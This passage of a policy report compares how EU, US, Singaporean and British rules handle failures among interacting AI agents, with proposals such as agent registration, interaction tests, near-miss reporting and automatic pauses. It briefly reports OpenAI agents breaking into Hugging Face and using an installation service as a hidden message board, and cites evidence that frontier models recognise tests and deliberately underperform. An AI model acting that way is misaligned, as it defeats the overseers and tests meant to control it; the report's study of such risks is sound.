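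The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, but it caused far less harm than those amounts. This helps explain why, as Nolan reported, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. SB 53 mentions harm from a model combined with other software only to exclude cases in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office could in principle connect a developer's reports with trouble at a bank, but the statute does not require developers to report how their agents interact with other companies' agents.

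Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that California has also passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. An outside auditor might notice that a lab had never considered how its payment agent would affect other systems, but the audit would not normally extend to the processor or the bank.

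Gardhouse and colleagues see one advantage in how California and New York base duties largely on the size of the developer, which avoids some of the EU's difficulty in deciding what an agent is for. But these duties don't cover smaller companies. In the payment failure, only the lab would have had duties, although switching off the fraud agent or the bank's agent might also have ended the loop.

### The White House accord and the Federal Trade Commission

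The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also promised to have internal teams check these controls, and to appoint an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

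All of this happens inside one company. If the lab had signed the accord, it would have had better controls against hacking, but those would not have detected an agent that split payments exactly as its customers wanted. The accord would not have covered the bank or the processor. It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

The signatories' most relevant promise may be to meet regularly to set standards. Six labs could, for instance, agree on how their agents should behave when a payment system slows down. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between labs to slow AI development. Companies may therefore hesitate to cooperate on network risks unless a statute or regulator permits it.

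On 4 October, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They have 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They are meant to consult operators of critical infrastructure, who are better placed than AI labs to describe failures like the payment failure.

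The FTC already has binding powers to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, without a new AI law. Crowell & Moring counts it among the federal regulators that are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. If the lab had told customers that its agent could not disrupt payments, the FTC might call that deceptive. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that a practice caused substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it.

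An FTC investigation could help establish what happened, because the agency can demand documents from companies. However, it usually acts after harm has occurred, and it has no general authority over banks. It could investigate the lab and probably the processor, but bank supervisors would have to examine the third agent.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore has published the guidance that deals most directly with groups of agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, decide when a person must approve an action and introduce agents gradually. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually, because new problems can appear when they interact.

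This advice might have prevented the payment failure if one organisation had owned all three agents, because it could have run them together in a simulation and seen the loop develop. If separate companies owned the agents, someone would first have to persuade the others to take part, since the framework is voluntary. Singapore's financial regulator could still intervene under its existing powers over banks and payment systems.

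The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The government expects existing regulators to apply their own powers to AI, guided by broad principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but cannot order a company to change one.

Existing British rules give this approach some strength in payments. They require banks and many payment companies to decide how much disruption to an important service is tolerable and to show that they can stay within that limit. These rules apply whatever causes the disruption, so nobody has to prove that an AI model was faulty. The Bank of England can also give directions to the operators of the most important payment systems. The bank and the processor would therefore have had a duty to prepare for disruption, and a regulator could have intervened on the day.

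The lab would be harder to reach because it supplies software to businesses and does not move money itself. The approach also depends on the sector. In the infusion pump shortage, for example, no health regulator has a comparable view of the purchasing agents that hospitals and wholesalers use. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could discuss a failure across several sectors, but it has no binding powers of its own, and the Bank of England is not one of its four members.

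### Duties, interactions and enforcement compared

| Regime | Who has a duty before harm | Coverage of interactions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with stricter duties for the most advanced models | The voluntary code lists coordination failures and collusion as sources of risk | AI Office; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, from December 2027 | Systems must be resilient to errors from other systems | Mostly national authorities |
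| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Covers spread among a service's users | European Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers of frontier models; New York's law starts in January 2027 | Focus on individual developers and severe harm | State authorities; up to $1 million per violation in California |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No specific commitment | None |
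| FTC powers | Most businesses, but generally not banks | Only through a company's own unfair or deceptive conduct | Investigations, orders and lawsuits |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents, voluntarily | Recommends testing agents together | None under the framework |
| United Kingdom | Companies in regulated sectors | Strong for payments, weaker elsewhere | Existing regulators |

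## Whom should binding rules cover, and what form should they take?

Most of the laws described so far bind a company because of one measurable fact, or trigger, such as how much computing power it used to train a model or how many people use its platform. As the payment failure showed, a trigger that covers only the most powerful models will miss many of the systems involved in a network failure.

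### Six possible triggers

Training computation is a popular trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year, so the rules would not burden the rest of the industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers computation to tests for dangerous capabilities because such tests can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

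A fixed threshold for training computation soon goes out of date, because the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be a sixteenth of the frontier level two years later. The paper also found no regime with an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. The regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) all count the computing used to train a model, but none imposes duties based on the computing used to run it. That paper accepts training computation as a first screen, but not as a way to govern a model after training.

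Revenue and spending are easier to verify, because large companies already keep audited accounts. Thresholds based on them also exempt universities and small start-ups. But a revenue threshold could miss a developer that earns nothing from a free model used in thousands of products.

Tested capability is a more direct measure of danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that these frameworks barely address who may obtain the capability downstream. Capability tests also typically look for abilities like helping to build a weapon. The bank's cash-management agent needed no such ability to cause harm, because it only had to delay payments at the wrong moment.

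A law could instead apply to highly autonomous agents. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure these qualities from signals inside the model, then set stricter limits for sensitive fields and an absolute ceiling. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing. Such a law might also miss the fraud agent, which has a narrow task and little freedom.

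If the law covered any agent used in payments, it would cover all three. Unless it set a minimum size, it would also cover a corner shop's bill-paying agent, which could hardly disrupt anything.

The remaining option is to base coverage on importance in the network, meaning how many others depend on a system and how easily they could replace it. Britain already does this in finance through its Critical Third Parties regime, which lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. In July 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as expected. Dependence also matters because it can attract attackers. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a provider becomes a more valuable target as more institutions rely on it, and beyond a certain number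 a rational attacker concentrates on it.

Deciding which AI systems to cover requires considering how long customers would need to replace a system, as well as how many customers it has. Suppose 10,000 firms use one payment agent and can switch to another in an hour, while 2,000 firms use a second agent that takes three weeks to replace. If both agents fail permanently, the first group loses 10,000 firm-hours of service and the second loses about a million.

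| Trigger | Lab's payment agent | Fraud agent | Bank's agent | What the regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Operations used in training |
| Revenue and AI spending | Covered | Probably not | Perhaps | Company accounts |
| Tested capability | Covered | Probably not | Not covered | Results of agreed tests |
| Autonomy | Probably covered | Perhaps not | Depends on its design | Behaviour or internal signals |
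| Area of use | Covered if the law lists payments | Same | Same | What customers use the agent for |
| Importance in the network | Covered | Covered if the processor is large | Covered | Dependents and time to replace |

Importance is the best criterion for deciding whom to cover when the concern is network risk, but regulators mostly lack the data to measure it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI developers scored an average of only 15% for information on downstream impact in a transparency index. It suggests getting data from the companies that host models, which can count downloads and queries even when a model's developer cannot. A legislature could limit the work by asking for these counts only in areas such as payments, energy and health.

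### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before Congress, combines computation with revenue and spending. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and its cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
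| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor each year; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

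The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both thresholds, so a start-up that spent $8 billion and earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier.

An earlier draft from June set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. That would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The newer test can cover a heavily funded lab before it has much revenue.

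The narrow coverage is deliberate. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

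### A single incident involving a frontier model

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable, and the harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". The definition also requires that the model help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, escape human control, or act without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault.

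Suppose dozens of companies build a total of 20,000 purchasing agents on small models, and the agents react to each other's orders and hoard medical supplies for a month. Each agent causes $100,000 in losses, for a total of $2 billion. The definition would not cover this harm because no frontier model is involved, a month of separate orders is hard to call a single incident, and over-ordering is not on the list. If all the agents ran on one frontier model and a faulty update set off the hoarding, a court might accept that there was a single incident involving a frontier model, but over-ordering would still not be on the list.

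The definition does cover some network harm. A frontier model only has to contribute materially to the harm, so a cyberattack it started could count even if thousands of smaller systems spread it. Hundreds of copies of one model attacking a company together, as happened to Hugging Face, could also count if the damage were large enough. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control.

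Congress could rewrite the phrase as "one or more connected incidents involving one or more AI systems" and drop the list of acts. But the bill imposes duties only on frontier developers, so Congress would also have to bind other companies. Foreseeability would then be a problem, because the maker of one purchasing agent cannot predict what thousands of other agents will do unless someone gives it information about them.

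### Developers, deployers and operators

Reed and colleagues set out what each company in an AI supply chain knows about the risk. The developer knows a model's limits but not how customers will use it. The companies that adapt the model for particular tasks are often smaller and less technically capable. The business that finally uses the agent understands the setting best, but it may never hear about faults its suppliers have found, sometimes because the suppliers keep them confidential. Reed and colleagues would leave that business with primary responsibility and give its suppliers duties that reflect what each contributes to the risk, knows about it, controls and can prevent.

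Under this approach, the lab in the payment failure would have substantial duties, because it could change how its agent handles late payments for thousands of customers at once. A rule that covered only customers would require each of them to make the same correction. The bank built its own agent, so it would have the duties of both a developer and a deployer (a company that puts an AI system to use).

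The FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on companies that only deploy other companies' models. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers to address catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate deployers, for example by setting rules for how hospitals use AI purchasing agents.

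The operator of a marketplace through which agents trade may be able to see both sides of an exchange and suspend an agent that misbehaves, which neither company in the pump case could do. The operator is therefore a natural target for duties about interactions. The maintainers of an open protocol have much less control, because they publish a specification and do not see the messages that agents send with it. A law could make them responsible for designing the protocol safely, but not for monitoring the traffic. When agents meet on the open web, there may be no operator, and the duties would have to fall on developers and deployers.

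### The same rule in three forms

A legislature that wanted to prevent another payment failure could write a prescriptive rule, which tells companies exactly what to do:

*A payment agent must not split a delayed payment, and must wait 30 minutes before sending it again.*

An inspector could check compliance using only the agent's logs. But the rule would not stop the agent from reacting to delays in another harmful way, such as suddenly moving all its payments to a second network.

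A performance-based rule sets a result and lets companies decide how to achieve it:

*In the regulator's standard test, a payment agent must send no more than 110 new payment instructions for every 100 that are delayed.*

Suppose the original agent splits each delayed payment into four new instructions, and the fraud agent delays 30% of them. Then 100 delayed instructions produce 400 new ones, of which 120 are delayed, so the backlog grows by a fifth each round. Under the rule, the same 100 would produce at most 110 new ones, of which 33 would be delayed. The backlog would shrink unless the fraud agent delayed more than about 91% of instructions.

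The regulator would need a realistic test that includes stand-ins for other companies' agents, and it would have to decide how much failure to tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that no major AI framework states an acceptable risk in numbers. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

Very low limits on failure rates are hard to verify by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Aviation regulators therefore also set rules for how engineers develop and check software.

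Levy and Perl propose a statistical method that makes small random changes to a system's inputs and estimates how often it fails. The resulting certificate is valid only for a stated range of inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks. In a network, other companies' agents supply many of the inputs, and an update to one of them could suddenly take the inputs outside the certified range.

A management-based rule requires companies to study and control their own risks:

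*A company that supplies or uses payment agents must identify how they could worsen a delay, test the likeliest ways, correct what it finds and review its plan every year.*

The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this form, because it requires large developers to write and follow a safety plan. The verifiers of very large developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no number for either. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill's lack of a fixed testing method, because verifiers could then improve their methods as the science develops.

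To enforce a management-based rule, a regulator must tell a good plan from a bad one, which takes more expertise than reading logs. Reed and colleagues found that this kind of duty was already the main compliance mechanism in the regimes they studied, but they think unpredictable agents weaken it. For example, the fraud agent's maker might write a careful plan that never mentions payment agents.

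For network risks, the form of a rule should depend on what the regulator knows. If the regulator already understands a feedback loop, it can prescribe a fix. If it suspects a danger but cannot yet describe it, requiring companies to plan for it is more realistic, provided they also receive information about the systems around them. The regulator should set performance limits only once there is a credible way to test for them.

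### Disclosure, registration and licensing

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or give it to an official, but lets the company carry on with its business. A registration rule also requires the company to join an official list, and the state normally has to accept a complete application. Licensing gives the state the most control, because the company needs permission that officials can refuse or withdraw.

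The FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish reports on new models. Large developers would also have to register and name their main owners and contacts, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day they operated without a current registration. The bill would require licences only for the organisations that verify developers' safety work.

The register would not show how many businesses depend on each model. Adding a rough figure would cost little, because a company that sells access to its model could supply one from its customer records. Licensing every agent would cost much more, and would help with network risks only if the licence conditions covered how agents interact.

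### Making rules before the harm occurs

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the consequences are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He favoured decisions that governments could later reverse or correct.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies this dilemma to rare, extreme harms from AI. Kolt argues for acting early because prevention can cost less than repair, early measures can keep other options open, and some harm is irreversible. Kolt calls the proposal "algorithmic preparedness" and sets out five principles. Governments should:

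- anticipate and reduce large-scale harm;
- use varied strategies that are unlikely to fail together;
- choose rules that still work as AI spreads;
- keep testing new strategies;
- give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

These principles suit network risks fairly well. Kolt criticises the proposed EU AI Act for treating AI mainly as a product safety issue, which protects individual consumers but neglects wider harm. The principle about the spread of AI is also a reason not to require a person to approve every action. People could not keep up with millions of fast exchanges, so Kolt wants governments to invest in automated auditing.

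Kolt also gives an example of how to test a strategy. Officials could pay people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, randomly vary the rewards, and compare the results with ordinary incident reports. They could then plant flaws to see whether anyone found them. For network risks, the planted flaw could be a harmless false message, and officials could record how far it spread.

One way to build this flexibility into a statute is delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature sets the goal and an agency writes the details. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans, and require a review every year. The official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could bring small models under the law if they became as dangerous as today's frontier models. Delegation can also cause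 delay. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute may create a duty but leave its operation to later rules.

A duty can also start automatically when a company crosses a threshold. Once the bill's initial one-year period has passed, a newly qualifying large developer would have 90 days to comply with the rules on safety plans, audits and registration. Using a threshold avoids burdening a company before its product matters. But Kolt notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of release. If a network duty also allowed 90 days to comply, a product that grew this fast could become hard to replace before the duty began.

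Trial periods let officials learn before they commit to a permanent rule. Prabhakar and colleagues describe regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system in a controlled setting before wider release. A sandbox might have exposed the payment loop if all three companies had taken part.

Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a rule. The transparency and auditing duties in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Expiry makes a mistaken rule easier to remove, but it also gives companies a reason to delay costly changes and lobby against renewal.

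Critics object that rules written in advance are likely to target the wrong thing. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them as such models became prominent. A network rule could have the same flaw. One that covered only official protocols for communication between agents would have missed the software installation service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

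Kolt concedes that officials have limited information about future risks and that some scholars think trying to prevent them is futile. Some of these scholars would focus on limiting the damage when systems fail. This is a strong objection to detailed prescriptive rules and to thresholds that can move only one way, but a weaker one to duties to keep records and report incidents, because the information collected helps regulators decide what to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls incident reporting a critical first step towards assessing the costs and benefits of regulation, and notes that governments can introduce it without imposing other requirements on AI companies.

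## Which duties would act on the network and not only on single models?

Six kinds of duty would address the connections between AI systems or their similarity, and most have an older counterpart in finance or transport.

| Duty | Who would carry it out | What it would mainly weaken | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and registration | Users of agents and a public registry | Hostile instructions and untraceable harm | Company and vehicle registration |
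| Tests of agents interacting | Developers and large users | Spreading errors, feedback loops and collusion | EU resilience rule for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Companies on both sides of an exchange | Failures that recur at different companies | Reports of IT failures by EU banks |
| Limits on dependence | Large users and their suppliers | Correlated failure | EU rules on technology suppliers to finance |
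| Automatic pauses | Operators of payment systems and marketplaces | Cascades and feedback loops | Trading halts on stock markets |
| System-wide stress tests | A supervisor and many firms | Feedback loops and correlated failure | Bank stress tests |

### Agent identifiers and registration

An agent identifier is a unique code that an agent presents when it deals with others. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose attaching two kinds of information to it. The first links the agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions. The second is a set of certificates containing claims that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use. Each running copy of an agent would have its own code, because copies of the same product can have different users and behave differently.

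In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) wants the law to require AI agents to be registered. She compares agents with companies, which must register an address where a claimant can deliver legal papers, so nobody has to track down the shareholders before suing. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a recruit is allowed to work in the country. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration, and with it most of its economic value. Private schemes bind only their members, so Hadfield thinks a public register is necessary to protect everyone else.

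In the infusion pump case, registration would have let the hospital group find out who was responsible for the wholesaler's agent and helped an investigator match the two companies' logs. It wouldn't have corrected the misread line in the stock file. Hadfield's main aim for agent registration is accountability, but the register could also record which model each agent runs on. An official could then see that forty hospital groups depended on the same model.

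Hadfield describes withdrawing registration as an "off-switch". Withdrawing it from a popular product could cause the sort of failure the power is meant to prevent. If officials suspended every copy of the payment agent described earlier, thousands of businesses could not pay their suppliers that day. The register could also fail. If every transaction needed a live check and the register worked 99.9% of the time, all registered agents would stop for a total of almost nine hours a year. Companies could instead accept a certificate that lasts 24 hours, but a suspended agent could then keep trading for up to a day.

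Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified. Criminals can steal identifiers or avoid using them. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests the ship-tracking system as a model for agents. International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity and position, but some oil smugglers switch off or falsify the signal. Registration would similarly work best for companies that already intend to obey the law.

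### Technical standards in late 2026

None of the main national standards for agent identity is compulsory yet. China has gone furthest, with seven national standards that cover identity codes, how agents discover other agents and how they use tools. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, describe them as "guiding" rules and report that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at a conference in July. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for identity standards but does not settle how agents will prove their identity, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

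In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its October blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), sets out ten principles. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, temporary access rights, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST says today's technology does not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST has not yet produced its practical guide, and private companies may ignore its guidance. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a federal registry of trusted agents, as CBS News reported in June in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

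Estonia's government has drafted a bill that would let people register a code for an AI agent. Registration would be optional. At first, each private individual could register only one agent and companies could register none, so the bill would not cover agents that do purchasing for hospitals. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, told ERR News (*Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*) that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a secure way to prove its identity.

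Knowing who owns an agent doesn't establish what it may do. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November a World Bank specialist rated existing systems as strong at confirming the identity of a person who approves an action, but that the means of confirming that a particular action falls within an agent's authority were still "to be built". That check was missing when the hospital group's agent cancelled its standing order. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* recommends pilots before regulators set the technical details. A legislature could still give a regulator the power to require identifiers now and leave the method for later.

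### Can identification become surveillance?

A register that links agents to people could reveal a great deal about those people. If it logged every check, officials could see that someone's agent had contacted a clinic, a defence lawyer and a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could threaten people's safety and deter whistleblowers. The history Hadfield draws on also supports this worry. States have long used registration to make people "legible" to officials, and colonial powers imposed surnames partly to make their subjects easier to administer.

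Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a later government could abuse a proposed system for reporting AI risks, even if a well-meaning one built it. The state could use the system to watch companies' capabilities or punish companies that fall out of favour. Mehta suggests legally limiting how officials use the data, collecting as little of it as possible, and setting expiry dates so that the system lapses unless legislators renew it.

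Chan and colleagues note that an identifier need not make the user's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for purposes such as legal action, or the identifier could show only that a real person is responsible. These safeguards would help, but they depend on the state following its own rules. A narrower duty would carry less risk. The law could require businesses to identify agents that trade or move money, while letting people's personal agents browse and search without identification. This would cover all the agents in the pump and payment cases.

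### Tests of agents interacting

Developers of important agents could be required to test how those agents behave with other agents, before release and after major updates. Nugteren recommends this for high-risk systems and general-purpose models in the EU wherever developers can foresee that their products will interact with others. The tests would cover competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals. Developers that had not tested interactions would have to disclose this. Regulators could also set up shared test sites for products from several companies.

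Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Both models are outdated, and the researchers were simulating an attacker who divides a harmful task between models. The experiment shows that testing models separately for safety can miss a danger, but it does not measure how often ordinary commercial agents would create one.

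Testing every combination is impossible. Fifty widely used agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the payment failure involved three agents. If each developer updated its agent once a month, at least one agent would change on most days, and earlier test results would start to go out of date.

Developers could instead test against simple stand-ins for common types of partner, such as a cautious fraud filter or a supplier that replies slowly. A stand-in that held back bursts of small payments would have exposed the problem with the lab's payment agent, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Mehta also cites evidence that frontier models sometimes recognise tests and deliberately underperform, so a good result in a test site does not prove good behaviour elsewhere.

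### Incident and near-miss reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

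The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million confidential reports since 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report to the regulator that can punish them. The regulator also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. The reports have exposed many hazards, but because they are voluntary, they cannot show how often those hazards occur. Flying became much safer over the same period for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much the system contributed.

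Shared reporting would probably be even more useful for AI agents, because one company may rarely see a problem that is common across the market. Suppose a fault in how agents exchange orders has a 2% chance of affecting each company in any month. Each company would see it about once every four years on average, but a market of a thousand companies would have about 20 cases a month. Even if companies reported only one case in ten, a central body would receive about two reports a month.

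Most current duties start later than this. In September 2026, CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents. Nugteren wants the EU to coordinate investigations across companies and to accept reports from outsiders, who may notice patterns that would not appear in any single company's logs.

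The reports would need to include records of what each agent received and sent. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts took over 30 hours to label the failure logs and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the cases. The researchers had complete logs, which companies in a dispute probably wouldn't share willingly.

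Reporting fails if companies do not recognise a near miss or fear that a report will be used against them in a lawsuit. Legislators could protect companies that promptly report accidental events from penalties, as in aviation. They should probably not extend this protection to serious harm, because a careless company could then avoid punishment by reporting it.

### Limits on dependence on one model or supplier

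A rule against too much dependence could cap one model's share of an essential service, or require companies to keep a working backup or plan how they would leave a supplier. Such a rule would mainly reduce correlated failure. Shur-Ofry adds a reason from network science. Heavily connected hubs usually make a single network more robust, but early research suggests they can make several interdependent networks more fragile once failures start to spread between them.

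More suppliers help only if customers can switch. Suppose three AI providers each serve a third of the market, and each has room for 20% more customers. If one fails, the other two can take on only 40% of its customers. The remaining 60%, or a fifth of the whole market, have no service. If all the failed provider's customers switch at once, they may also overload the providers that still work. A rule on backups would therefore need to cover spare capacity as well as the number of suppliers. It would also need to cover hidden connections between suppliers, such as the reliance on Cloudflare that took down both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025.

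The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier and plan how to leave suppliers of critical services, but it does not cap any supplier's share. In November 2025, European supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, which lets the supervisors inspect those suppliers and make recommendations. The list includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which sell access to AI models, but no specialist AI lab.

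Under Britain's Critical Third Parties regime, a designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major suppliers of foundation models to become candidates once British finance relies on them. They see two main weaknesses in the regime. Foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and the regulator must combine information from many firms but may lack the expertise to do so. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators might require the AI suppliers to do this analysis, which would give the suppliers considerable influence over how officials understand the risk.

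Both regimes are too new to have a record of preventing failures. At first, their registers may prove more useful than their powers over suppliers, because nobody can limit dependence without knowing where it is. Outside finance, there is usually no comparable register.

### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause stops or slows activity when a measurement passes a set limit. In the payment failure, the backlog grew by a fifth in each round. If each round took ten minutes, the backlog would be almost nine times its original size after two hours. If the payment system stopped accepting re-sent payments once the backlog had grown by half, it would break the loop after 30 minutes, with the backlog at about 1.7 times the original.

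The operator of a payment system or marketplace should usually control the pause, because it sees traffic from many companies. Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels" for software that acts on people's behalf. An operator could then close the agent channel while staff continued to pay wages by hand. Closing the channel would fail if agents could use the website meant for people, or if too few of them used the agent channel.

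A badly placed pause makes matters worse. The fraud agent in the payment failure was a kind of automatic brake, and it added to the delays that kept the loop going. Pausing all payments would have made two million people wait even longer for their wages, when pausing only the re-sent payments would have broken the loop.

Stock markets have used trading halts for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the halt and so bring it about.

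In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market as intended and found little sign of a magnet effect. But the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. The halts also did not prevent large losses, and the index ended 16 March down 12%.

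China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%, leaving traders little room between the two limits. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening and acknowledged that it might have had a magnet effect.

Halting only part of a market can also confuse traders in the rest of it. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed 1,278 halts on 471 individual shares and funds. Traders could not easily value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, which made prices less reliable elsewhere.

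Traders can use a 15-minute pause to read the news and reconsider, but an AI agent might wait and then carry on with the same plan. A rule that imposes a pause should therefore require agents to cancel their queued actions and check current conditions before they restart. Tests of interacting agents could show whether they do this.

### System-wide stress tests

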